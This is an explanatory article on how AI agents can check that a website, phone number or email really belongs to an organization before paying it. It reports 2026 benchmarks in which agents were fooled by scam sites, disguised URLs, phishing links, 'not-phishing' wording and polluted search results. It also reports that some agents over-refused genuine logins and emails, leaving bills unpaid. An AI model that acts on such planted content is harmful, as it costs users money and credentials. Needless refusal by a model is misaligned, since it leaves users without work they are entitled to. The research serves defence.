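# How AI agents can verify an organization's official channels before acting

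## What an agent has to establish before it deals with an organization

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for a user, such as paying a bill, logging in to an account, placing an order or phoning a company. Most of these actions involve an organization, and before acting, the agent has to work out whether a website or phone number really belongs to that organization. People largely rely on habit for this, using a bookmark or the details on last month's bill. An agent may have only a one-line instruction and a page of search results, where impostors can pay to appear at the top.

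Organizations can make this easier by publishing statements about themselves in a form that software can check. A statement an organization makes about itself, such as "this is our support number", is a first-party assertion. An official channel is a website, phone number, email domain, account, payment address or software endpoint (an address where one program contacts another) that an organization has authorized for dealing with it. The relying party is whoever checks a statement and acts on the result, which here is the agent. The term comes from computer security, where Microsoft defines it as the person or computer that uses the information in a certificate to make a security decision.

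Much of the 2026 work on "agent identity" is about how websites can identify agents, which doesn't help an agent confirm that it is paying the right water company, for example. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol that lets an agent sign its requests so that a website can tell which agent or operator sent them. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) covers similar schemes from the network company Cloudflare, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources on how to identify agents and hold them accountable.

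### The Northfield Water bill

Northfield Water is a fictional utility. A user owes it $84.20 on account 5518, due on 20 December, and asks an agent to pay. The agent searches the web and the user's mailbox and finds a website at northfieldwater.example, a second website at northfieldwater-billpay.example with the same logo, a phone number in a search engine's AI summary, and an email containing a payment link. All four appear to be ways to pay the bill.

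Customers of real utilities encounter the same mixture. Salina Post's *Evergy Urges Customers to be Vigilant for Scams* (2026) carries a warning from Evergy, an electricity company with 1.7 million customers in Kansas and Missouri. Scammers build sites with Evergy's logo and often pay for them to appear first in search results. They also publish blog posts that appear to explain how to manage an Evergy account but contain false phone numbers and links. Evergy advises customers to pay only through its own website. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, tells people to use the company's website or the number on their bill, and to scroll past paid search results. This advice is sensible, but someone without a bill to hand must already know which website is the company's.

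### Domains, signatures and certificates

A domain name is a series of labels separated by dots, such as northfieldwater.example. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the distributed database that maps these names to pieces of data called DNS records. One record might hold the numerical address of Northfield Water's web server, and another might hold the name of its mail server. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) explains that the system works by delegation from a common root. The root's administrators delegate an ending such as .com to an operator, the operator delegates names under that ending to the organizations that register them, and each organization can create further names under its own.

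Northfield Water holds northfieldwater.example, so it can set up pay.northfieldwater.example without asking anybody. The new name is a subdomain because it ends with the whole parent name, label by label. Neither northfieldwater-billpay.example nor northfieldwater.billpay.example is a subdomain of northfieldwater.example, and whoever holds billpay.example controls the second. Domain control means the practical ability to change a domain's records or website. A thief who has stolen the password to Northfield Water's DNS account also has domain control until someone notices the theft.

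A digital signature lets a reader check that a text came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, describes the procedure. Northfield Water generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a list of its phone numbers, it runs the list through a hash function, which condenses text of any length into a short digest. It then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The agent receives the list and the signature, computes the list's digest itself, and uses the public key to check that digest against the signature.

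In RSA, one of the three signature methods that NIST approves, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a pair (n, d), where n is the product of two secret primes. Leaving aside some padding, the signature on a digest h is s = h^d mod n, the remainder when h^d is divided by n. The agent checks whether s^e mod n equals h. If one digit of a phone number in the signed data changes, h changes and the check fails. NIST cautions that a verifier may infer from a failed check only that this signature does not verify with this key, and nothing about whether the data is correct.

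The harder problem is knowing whose key it is. Anyone can generate a working key pair, sign a message with it and, in NIST's example, claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate addresses this by binding a public key to a domain, an organization or a logo in a document signed by a certificate authority (CA), which checks applicants before it issues certificates. But the agent needs another public key to check the CA's signature, and then has to establish whose key that is. This chain of checks ends at a trust anchor, a key or institution that the relying party, here the agent, accepts without further proof. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements*, from the internet standards body IETF, adds that an anchor comes with data limiting what it is authoritative for. For example, a relying party might use an anchor only to establish which key belongs to which domain.

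### Five questions in one

"Is this really them?" sounds like a single question. For an agent about to pay a bill it is five.

1. Which organization did the user mean?
2. Which domain does that organization control?
3. Does this statement come from whoever controls that domain?
4. Does the statement list this channel as official?
5. Is this particular request authorized?

The agent can get any one of these wrong while everything else checks out.

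Suppose two utilities in different states are both called Northfield Water, and the agent picks the wrong one. It finds that utility's real domain and a genuine statement listing a real payment page. That utility also has an account 5518 with a balance due, so the payment goes through and is credited to a stranger's account. No signature check would have caught the mistake, because nothing was forged.

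The agent may also have the right utility in mind but mistake northfieldwater-billpay.example for its domain. The owner of that lookalike domain (a domain chosen to be mistaken for another organization's) can obtain a certificate for it, sign a list of "official channels" and put a payment page on the list. The list does come from whoever controls the domain, it does include the page, and the $84.20 is due. The agent is wrong only about whose domain it is, so every later check passes but verifies the wrong party.

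An agent that knows the utility and its domain can still trust a false phone number if it checks the number against a page the utility doesn't control. For example, it might find the number from the AI summary on a page headed "Northfield Water: official contacts" that is actually a blog post Northfield Water has never seen. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), citing a report in Wired, says false numbers probably reach Google's AI summaries because scammers publish them beside company names on low-profile sites. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that victims lost money. In other scams, the agent would have no web page or domain to inspect. Malwarebytes' *massive utility scam campaign spreads via online ads* (2024) found 28 advertisers running more than 300 fraudulent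 utility ads on mobile phones, most of which prompted the user to dial a number instead of opening a website.

It can be unclear whether a channel is official even when a real company runs it and does pay the bills. Doxo, an American bill-payment service, is the best documented case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Doxo, Inc* (2026), Doxo handles payments to more than 115,000 billers. It has partnerships with 2,374 of them, and is their primary or only online payment option, but it has no relationship with the other 98% or so. In one search that an FTC investigator captured, the top result was headed "LabCorp | Pay Your Bill Online" and led to Doxo, while the website of LabCorp, a medical testing company, came second. Doxo's page disclaimed any affiliation in small gray type.

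An agent can't tell from Doxo's website whether the site is official for a given biller, because that depends on what the biller has authorized. If Northfield Water's genuine list of channels omits such a site, it is the wrong place to pay, even if the agent has the right utility, the right domain, an authentic statement and a real bill. The payment may well arrive, but it may be late or have a fee added. About 500 billers complained to Doxo, some of them because customers who believed they had paid on time were angry about late charges. The court left for trial the question of whether Doxo had misled people into thinking it was an official channel. In August 2026, as Payments Dive reported, Doxo agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the allegations, and to stop misrepresenting its relationship with billers.

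Finally, the agent has to establish that the organization approved the request itself. The emailed link might open Northfield Water's real payment page, on its real domain and signed list, but the page might show a $400 "reconnection deposit" that nobody at the utility approved. A thief may have taken over an employee's account, or the utility's own billing software may have added the charge without authorization.

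Infoblox, a network security company promoting its own DNS standard for agents, gives a hypothetical business example. Beacon, a pump manufacturer, receives an invitation to bid on 120 industrial pumps from a procurement agent at Acme, a long-standing customer. Beacon confirms that the domain is Acme's and that signed DNS records vouch for the agent's host name. Beacon bids, the agent tells it that it has won, and Beacon ships the pumps. Ten days later, Acme's distributor wants the money back. Acme had set up a second agent to handle detailed bids, and the first had no permission to accept them. Beacon's checks had all returned correct results, but none of them covered what the agent was allowed to do.

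### Authenticity, truth and authority

Beacon confused authenticity with authority, which is easy to do. Authenticity concerns who made a statement, while authority concerns whether the speaker was entitled to make it or to commit the organization by making it. Even an authentic statement from a fully authorized person can be false.

Signatures and certificates help establish authenticity. But W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft format for signed digital credentials, states that verifying a credential does not show that its claims are true. The verifier still has to judge the issuer and the claims by its own rules before relying on them. W3C, the web's main standards body, made the format a formal recommendation in May 2025.

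Courts sometimes hold an organization responsible for a statement that is authentic but wrong. A chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about a fare, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* recounts that a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. In the Infoblox story, Beacon's lawyers make a related argument based on "apparent authority", the doctrine that an organization can be bound by someone it allows to appear to act for it. Such rules help decide who bears the loss afterwards, but an agent can't use them to establish, when it pays, whether the utility wants the money.

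### The case for first-party assertions as ground truth

An agent should treat Northfield Water's own statement of its official channels as ground truth, the reference against which it checks everything else, because a payment page is official only if the utility has authorized it. A search ranking, a directory entry or a model's memory of its training data is at best a second-hand account of a decision that only the utility can make. On many other subjects, an organization's statements about itself are less reliable. If Northfield Water publishes a statement that its water is clean, for example, a laboratory can show otherwise.

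The argument for paying the water bill has five premises, one answering each of the five questions. The user meant the Northfield Water that supplies their home. That utility controls northfieldwater.example. The signed list of channels comes from whoever controls that domain. The list names pay.northfieldwater.example as an official place to pay. The utility has authorized this request for $84.20 on account 5518. If all five are true, an agent that pays $84.20 there is paying the organization the user had in mind, in the amount it asked for and through a channel it chose.

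The argument doesn't depend on a page's appearance or search ranking, which are the things an impostor can most easily copy or buy. It also doesn't require a new institution to keep a master list of every company's phone numbers, since each organization can publish its own under a domain name it already holds. Infoblox, whose proposal starts from the same idea, calls domain ownership "the foundational proof of trust on the internet".

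## How well agents recognize impostors, and how much a trusted reference helps

Northfield Water's signed list of channels would add little if an agent could tell a fake billing page from the real one by looking. In 2026, several research groups tested how well agents can do this and how the results change when agents are given the correct domain. On their own, agents accepted between a tenth and nearly all of the impostors, depending on the model and the test. Having the correct domain for comparison usually helped a great deal, but in these experiments the researchers already knew it and gave it to the agents.

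### Judging a site by its pages

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from 88,009 web addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams. The researchers built 363 working copies of scam sites in 26 languages, which ran locally so that no money could move. They also built 53 legitimate sites the same way, to catch agents that avoided scams only by refusing to do anything. Each agent began on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying or submitting a password.

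Of the six models, GPT-5.6 Luna took the final step in 11% of runs on scam sites, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 18%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%. All six completed at least 94% of the legitimate tasks. The models went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, as a fake water bill would, but in only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

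In a separate test on the same sites, Wu and colleagues replaced the task with a direct question about whether the site was legitimate. The agents correctly identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. During the original tasks, agents had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead in 45% of the runs where they were deceived. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the site would not count toward the rental, and then paid it. Agents that voiced a concern but continued mostly gave the user's request as their reason.

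The researchers tested a one-sentence warning on three of the models, adding "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details" to the user's request. Deception fell by 24 percentage points, and on payment tasks it fell from 34% to 2%, while completion of legitimate tasks dropped by only 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

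Wu and colleagues also varied what the agents could see. Hiding the site's address raised the deception rate by only 2 points. Removing fake reviews, security seals and staff pages raised it by 5 points. That increase could be due to chance, but if these features had been fooling the agents, removing them should have lowered the rate. When the researchers gave Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash access to a search engine and some site-checking services, neither model used them in 100 runs.

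So the agents mostly looked for signs of fraud on the page and hardly checked whose site it was. Only 3.2% of the responses that flagged a scam relied on the address alone. The researchers had made sure that each site displayed a sign of fraud before the final step. They added the sign themselves on about half of the sites, because many real scams show none until the victim has paid. A scammer could copy Northfield Water's page and ask for the $84.20 that the user expects to pay, without promising anything like the 8,000% return that one of the investment sites did. The domain would then be the only thing wrong.

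The closest cases in the experiment are sites that posed as another brand on a domain the brand didn't own. These sites deceived the models 12% to 25% of the time, but a site could combine several kinds of fraud, which gave the models other clues. An imitation without those clues might deceive them more often. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether agents are easier or harder to deceive than the people they act for.

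### Reading the address

If only the domain is wrong, the agent has to identify it correctly within the address, because whoever holds a domain can put misleading words before or after it. For example, whoever holds billpay.example can create northfieldwater.billpay.example.

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this trick on 12 models, most of them now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. It took the domains of real malicious websites and disguised them by adding text to the subdomain, the path after the domain, or the parameters at the end. Some disguises copied a famous domain, for example by putting www.google.com at the front of the attacker's address. Others used reassuring descriptions, such as the path "this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service". The full set contains 61,845 disguised addresses, and the models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of those they saw.

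Plain reassurance fooled models more often than imitation did, with average acceptance rates of 71.5% and 60.9%. Kong and colleagues suggest that models have seen google.com often enough in training to notice when it turns up in an odd place. That would help little with a local utility's domain, which models have probably seen far less often. Both rates reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve against models of that generation. They are higher than ordinary scam links would produce, because when a set of disguises did poorly against a model, the researchers had other models rewrite it until it did better.

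### Giving the agent the right domain

In both of these experiments, the agent had to decide whether something looked wrong. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agent also has a reference to compare with. They invented 15 services, including banks, shops and government offices, and gave each one an official domain. The agents held made-up passwords and personal records for these services. In the main test, a user named a service, supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in. Half of the links were genuine and half were phishing, and the two halves otherwise matched.

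The researchers measured the leak rate, which is the share of phishing runs in which the agent submitted any account information. They also measured the false-refusal rate, which is the share of genuine runs in which it submitted nothing, for any reason. An agent could get a perfect leak rate by always refusing, or a perfect false-refusal rate by always complying, so the two rates have to be interpreted together.

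Averaged over four levels of help, leak rates ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. At one level, the agent had only a one-line description of its role. At another, it also had general advice to act safely. At a third, it had the service's official domain and instructions to compare it with the page's domain before entering credentials, and to stop unless the two matched exactly. At the last, it had a tool that made the comparison. The table shows the combined effect of the official domain and the instruction to compare.

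| Model | Leak rate, no help | Leak rate, official domain supplied | False refusals, no help | False refusals, official domain supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
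| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |

GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it signed in to genuine sites much more often. General safety advice had only lowered the leak rate to 70.3%. Such advice doesn't identify the real site. One phishing trick changed the ending of a domain, from kestrel-credit.example to kestrel-credit.invalid. Since the bank was fictional, no model could have learned the right ending in training, and nothing in the address shows which is official. Once the agent has the official domain, it can reject the wrong site and use the right one.

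Most of the remaining leaks happened when the domain name was correct but the connection wasn't secure. The researchers used eight phishing tricks equally often, and two of them left the domain name correct. One of these displayed the correct name over plain HTTP. HTTPS encrypts the connection and requires the server to prove with a certificate that it holds the domain. Plain HTTP does neither, so someone who controls the network in between can read a password or answer in place of the real site. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of the HTTP cases, compared with 9.4% of the cases with a misspelled domain. Most of the larger models did better with the other trick, which displayed a certificate warning before the login form.

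Comparing domain names can't catch either of these two tricks, which made up a quarter of the phishing cases. With the official domain supplied, none of the five commercial models leaked passwords in more than a quarter of cases. That suggests they caught nearly every wrong domain, and that refusing to send passwords over an insecure connection would prevent much of the remaining leakage. The two small open models still sent passwords to domains that clearly didn't match the official one.

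Ahmed and colleagues didn't test the domain and the instruction separately in this part of the experiment, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. A more important limit is that the domain they supplied was always correct, which they could ensure because they had invented the services. The result shows how much a correct reference helps an agent that has one, but not where an agent would get Northfield Water's official domain. If someone had given the agent northfieldwater-billpay.example as the official domain, the same instruction would have led it to trust the impostor and reject the real utility.

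Even a correct reference may not be enough if a language model does the comparing. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) gave five open models misspelled versions of 64 brands' names and asked whether to raise an alert. They added words to each name, some neutral, such as "not-archived", and some denying a threat, such as "not-phishing". When the prompt included the brand's official domain, Llama 3.3 70B still flagged only 44.8% of the names with denials, compared with 90.2% of those with matching neutral words. Gemma 3 27B, with the same prompt, flagged them all.

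The names were artificial and the models saw no web pages, so the figures don't predict how often a real attack would succeed. But a few words inside the fake name were enough to sway one of the models, even though the official domain wasn't hidden and the attacker issued no commands. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether two domains are identical, and wording like "not-phishing" doesn't affect the result.

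### Refusing, and still getting the bill paid

An agent can also avoid leaks by doing very little. In another part of CredLeakBench, the agent watched an inbox and nobody asked it to sign in anywhere. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but it submitted nothing in 88.3% of the genuine cases. The user's wording had a similar effect when the user did ask for a login. When the user told GPT-5-mini to check the link first, its leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. How cautious an agent should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

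Refusing a phishing link also leaves the original problem unsolved. The $84.20 is still due on 20 December, even if the email about it was fake. Ahmed and colleagues therefore built cases in which a phishing email was about a real problem and the agent could find a trusted address in its stored account records or in an older, genuine email. The agent succeeded if it ignored the link and signed in at the trusted address without leaking anything.

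Few agents recovered. GPT-5-mini did best, recovering in 27.7% of cases, but it leaked in another 10.4% and left the task undone in the rest. Opus 4.8 never leaked, but it never recovered either. It usually flagged the email and stopped there, which left the bill unpaid, though some users may prefer that.

The form of the reference also mattered. GPT-5-mini recovered in 38.1% of cases when its records held the full sign-in address, and in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email and work out the address from that. Gemini 3.6 Flash recovered in only 2.2% of cases without guidance, but in 34.4% when told to release data only on an account's official domain and to go there itself if a message asked for something. The same policy made no real difference to GPT-5-mini.

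### Comparing a message with itself

An agent that doesn't have an organization's official domain may compare an email's links with the sender's address instead. If a payment link leads to a different domain from the sender's, something may be wrong. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested this rule as part of PhishNChips, a benchmark in which 11 models judged 2,000 emails under ten different sets of standing instructions. A language model wrote the text of all the emails, and half were phishing messages containing real malicious links.

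Under the matching rule, the models caught 84.6% of ordinary phishing emails, in which the sender's domain usually differs from the link's. Litvak also tested 73 phishing emails that used the same domain for both, which an attacker can arrange by registering a domain for about $10 a year. The models caught only 43.1% of these. GPT-4o-mini fell from 98.7% to 30.1%. With a minimal instruction that didn't mention matching domains, the models caught an average of 81.2% of the same 73 emails, so the rule had made them worse at detecting this kind of phishing.

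The models were following the rule correctly. Most of the longer explanations for letting an email through cited the matching domains as evidence that it was legitimate. In a few, the model noticed something odd but set it aside because the domains matched. But a match shows only that the same party may control both the sender's address and the link. An attacker's email from billing@northfieldwater-billpay.example with a link to northfieldwater-billpay.example would pass. It would also pass email authentication, which checks that a message came from the domain it claims, because the attacker owns that domain.

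The rule also blocks legitimate emails, because many organizations send links to a meeting service, a document host or an outside billing company. Litvak wrote another 100 legitimate emails of this type. Under the matching rule, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. The rule had looked much safer in the main test only because 98.4% of the legitimate emails there had matching domains.

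Litvak also tried telling the models that they could block an email with matching domains if something else seemed wrong. Ten of the 11 then caught more of the 73, but several blocked too many legitimate emails to be usable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, blocked 51.9% of them. On the ten hardest phishing emails, three of the retested models still let through 70% to 90%. One problem was that the models had no facts about the domains and guessed instead. GPT-4o-mini called one attacker's domain "established". Litvak concludes that better instructions can't solve this, and that agents need outside information such as a domain's age or a list of approved senders.

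Litvak's test differs from CredLeakBench in the source of the second domain. Ahmed and colleagues gave the agent a domain the attacker could not change, while in Litvak's test the attacker wrote both items the agent compared.

### Getting the reference from memory or search

An agent might have learned an organization's domain in training. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 where to log in to various brands' sites. The model's answers contained 131 hostnames, and 34% of the domains behind them did not belong to the brand. Netcraft sells protection against phishing and the model is now old, but researchers have since asked newer models similar questions.

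The results are better for famous companies. Chiba and colleagues asked their five open models for the official domains of the 64 brands, most of them technology companies, and the models got between 54 and 61 right. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) set a harder task, asking four Gemini and Claude models to list exactly 50 domains belonging to each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. On average, 82% of the domains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed from memory were real and belonged to the brand, and the other models scored lower. The models did worst on companies with few public domains, for which they invented plausible names that did not exist. Requiring exactly 50 probably encouraged this, but a made-up domain is still worse than no answer because an attacker can register it.

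A model that can recall some of a company's domains may still be unable to tell whether a particular domain belongs to it. When Mashood and Nabeel tested this, models working from memory wrongly rejected 74% to 92% of the brands' own domains. They seldom approved a false one, mainly because they rejected nearly every domain. Looking up who had registered the domain cut the wrong rejections to between 20% and 33%. Part of that improvement comes from the test's design, because the researchers had used registration records to decide which domains belonged to each brand. Web search didn't help, but the search tool often returned nothing.

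All of these brands are large and much imitated. A model's training data probably contains far less about a local water company, so an agent looking for Northfield Water will probably have to search and rely on whatever other people have published. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured how easily a false page can steer a model's answer. They collected ten search results for each of 225 products, replaced a real brand in some of the pages with an invented one, and asked 12 models for recommendations. They left the rest of each page unchanged and added no hidden instructions.

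When the top three results were altered, the models recommended the invented brand between 13.3% and 73.8% of the time. In a smaller test on six open models, a single altered page led to a recommendation in up to 27% of cases when it was the top result, but only 1% to 4% in any lower position. The top position may not be very hard to reach, because in 52.4% of the searches the first result was a forum, blog or similar site where anyone with an account can post.

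Models recommended the fake least often when they had prior knowledge of the market. On average, the 12 models recommended it in 22.8% of cases for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants. Some models supported the recommendation with praise that appeared in none of the pages, such as a claim that technical communities often recommended the fake.

Luo and Chen tested products, not phone numbers or payment pages, so their rates don't apply directly to those. But the false support numbers in Google's AI summaries probably got there the same way. A model is also unlikely to have learned a utility's phone number well enough to detect a substitute.

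The remedies they tried did little or backfired. Telling the models to be wary of unfamiliar brands raised the rate of fake recommendations by 10.5 points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A warning had worked well in ScamWorld, perhaps because a careful agent could find evidence of fraud on the scam sites there. A page with one name swapped contains no such evidence. Moving edited publications and companies' own sites above forums and blogs in the results helped all six models tested, but removed only about a sixth of the fake recommendations.

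Requiring a brand to appear in at least four of the ten pages caught 90% of the fakes but also rejected 63% of the legitimate recommendations. Agreement between pages would be even weaker evidence for a phone number, because directories and blogs can copy a wrong number from one another, and a scammer can post the same number on as many sites as the filter requires.

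## Proving that a statement comes from whoever controls a domain

Suppose the agent has the right domain, northfieldwater.example, from a paper bill the user photographed. It still has to establish that the web page it loads, the DNS record it looks up and the email it reads come from whoever controls that domain. Good tools exist for this, and they work as well for a small water company as for a bank.

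### Control, ownership and honesty

Domain control is the practical ability to change a domain's records or website. It doesn't prove ownership, since a web agency hired by the owner may also have it. It doesn't prove legal identity either, since a company, a private person or someone using a false name can hold a domain. Nor does it prove honesty, since any of them can publish lies there.

Someone can pass a test of domain control while controlling only part of the domain. *Domain Control Validation using DNS* (Sahib, Huque and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes the usual test as showing that someone has enough control over a domain to place a given piece of text in its DNS records. An administrator can let a colleague add records under a single prefix, and the colleague can then pass a test that relies on that prefix without having authority over anything else. Sahib and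 colleagues warn that a DNS challenge often doesn't make clear whether a pass covers one host name or the whole domain, so someone may end up with broader rights than the administrator meant to give.

### A random token in a TXT record

Suppose Northfield Water wants a certificate for its website. The DNS version of the test, called a DNS challenge, goes like this:

1. The utility's server asks a CA for a certificate for northfieldwater.example.
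2. The CA generates a long random token and sends it to the server.
3. The server publishes a value computed from the token in a TXT record, a DNS record that holds free text, at _acme-challenge.northfieldwater.example.
4. The CA looks up that name and compares the text it finds with the value it expects.
5. If they match, the CA signs a certificate binding the server's public key to northfieldwater.example.

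The certificate authority (CA) issues a token that nobody could have guessed in advance. If the token then appears in the domain's records, whoever asked for the certificate can evidently change those records or get someone else to. *Domain Verification using DNS* shows a real record for Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues certificates automatically. The record is a string of 43 random-looking characters. According to an IETF draft for a newer variant, the string is a digest computed from the token, and the CA's server follows any aliases in the DNS until it reaches a matching record.

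The order of events matters because anyone can read the token once it is in the DNS. Sahib and colleagues point out that a later owner of the domain could have copied an old token, so its continued presence doesn't prove that the same person is still in control. In 2025, however, certificate authorities (CAs) adopted a method that leaves a record in place permanently. Slaughter (2025) explains in *VOTING PERIOD Begins* that the record names an account with the CA, so the account holder can renew certificates without changing the DNS each time.

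No one at the certificate authority (CA) has to review the application. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that CAs and browser makers have agreed on for public web certificates, require a CA to check an organization's identity only if the certificate will include the organization's name or address. A domain-validated certificate includes neither, so a CA can issue one without knowing whether the applicant supplies water.

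Under the rules, the control check behind a valid certificate can be almost 400 days old, because a certificate can last for up to 200 days and a CA can issue it based on a check made up to 200 days earlier. Both limits are falling in stages, and from March 2029 the check will be at most 57 days old.

### What an HTTPS connection adds

When the agent opens https://northfieldwater.example, the server sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign part of the opening exchange. The agent's software checks that signature, confirms that the certificate hasn't expired and covers the exact host name in the address, and follows the CA's signature back to a trust anchor. The two sides then encrypt everything they send in a way that reveals any alteration.

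If the agent downloads a page of contact details over this connection, the page came from a server whose key a CA has tied to northfieldwater.example. The connection doesn't show who wrote the page or whether the phone number on it is right. The agent also can't use a saved copy to prove to someone else where the page came from, because HTTPS protects the connection but doesn't sign the page.

This protection depends on every CA that the agent's software trusts, since any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. An organization can limit the risk with a CAA record, a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for its domain. All public CAs must check this record before issuing. From March 2027, they must also obey two further restrictions in these records, which Northfield Water could use to limit issuance to its own account at one CA and to a particular method of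 checking that the requester controls the domain.

### Signing the DNS itself

HTTPS doesn't protect statements that an organization publishes directly in the DNS, such as the list of servers allowed to send its email, and ordinary DNS answers aren't signed. Sahib and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this to get a certificate for someone else's domain. The attacker requests a challenge for the domain, receives a token from the certificate authority (CA), and sends the CA a forged DNS answer containing that token. Without signatures, the CA can't distinguish the forgery from a real record.

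DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) describes it as a hierarchy of keys that starts at the DNS root, whose operators sign with a 2,048-bit RSA key. To check a record at northfieldwater.example, software starts with the root's public key, which is its trust anchor. The root publishes a signed DS record containing a digest of the .example operator's key. The software fetches that key, confirms that it matches the digest, and uses it to check another DS record, which contains a digest of Northfield Water's key. After fetching Northfield Water's key and matching it to that digest, the software uses it to verify the signature on the record the agent wanted. If anyone has altered an answer, one of these checks fails.

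A valid signature shows that the record came from the domain, but perhaps not that it is the latest version. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) notes that an attacker can replay an old signed answer until its signature expires. Most devices also leave the checking to a resolver, a server that looks up names for them, and DNSSEC doesn't protect the link between the device and the resolver. An agent that relies on DNS records for payments should therefore check the signatures itself or use a trusted resolver over an encrypted connection.

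The owner of a domain with signed DNS records can also rely less on CAs by using a standard called DANE. The owner publishes a DNS record identifying the server's certificate, and software that supports DANE checks that the server's certificate matches the record. If someone tricked a CA into issuing a second certificate, that certificate would fail the check. DANE needs DNSSEC because otherwise an attacker who could forge DNS answers could forge this record too.

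Few organizations sign their DNS records. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), a guest article on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, puts validation at 36% and secure delegation at 7% in 2025. CircleID explains that the first figure is the share of users' queries that go through a resolver that checks signatures, and the second is the share of domains that have signed records to check. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), an analysis of Cloudflare data, found that 9.9% of queries in the third quarter of 2026 were for signed domains, but only 0.57% were validated end to end.

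Setting up DNSSEC often takes several manual steps, and a mistake in the DS record can make a domain unreachable for anyone whose resolver checks signatures. According to APNIC, the operators of several country-code domains, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se, have automated the process. The operator of .com, which accounts for 42% of all domains, needs approval to do so from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system.

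So few domains are signed that an agent can't treat a missing signature as suspicious. But if an expected signature fails validation, CAs may not treat the failure as permission to issue a certificate, and an agent could sensibly follow the same rule before making a payment. Since March 2026, CAs have also had to check DNSSEC when they look up a challenge token, so Northfield Water would benefit from signing its records even if the agents that visit its site never check DNS signatures themselves.

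### Tying an email to a domain

An email has two sender addresses: the envelope address, which mail servers use while relaying the message, and the "From" address, which the recipient sees. Email originally had no way to verify either. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich et al., 2026) explains how three later standards use DNS records to add a check.

With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send email for the domain, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on it. SPF covers only the envelope address, so a scammer can put their own domain there, pass the check, and still write billing@northfieldwater.example in the "From" line.

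With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature covering the message body and some of the headers. The receiver checks the signature with a public key from the signing domain's DNS records. If there is no signature, the receiver can't tell whether the message is fake or the sender doesn't use DKIM.

DMARC connects SPF and DKIM to the address the recipient sees. A message passes if it satisfies either check for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. In the DMARC record, the domain's owner also asks receiving servers to do nothing about messages that fail ("none"), treat them as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

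If an email from billing@northfieldwater.example passes DMARC, the agent can conclude that it came from a server the utility has authorized or carries the utility's signature. A failure is harder to interpret because forwarding and configuration mistakes can make genuine messages fail. For this reason, Länge and colleagues recommend that domain owners start with a policy of "none" and read the failure reports before moving to "reject". If the domain has chosen "reject", the agent can be more confident that a failed message is fake, because the owner has told everyone to refuse such messages.

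Subdomains can have a separate, weaker DMARC policy. If Northfield Water set "reject" for its main domain and "none" for subdomains, a scammer could send email from accounts@billing.northfieldwater.example, even though the utility never created the billing subdomain. The address would pass a comparison with the official domain because it ends in northfieldwater.example. An agent therefore has to check the DMARC result as well as the domain name.

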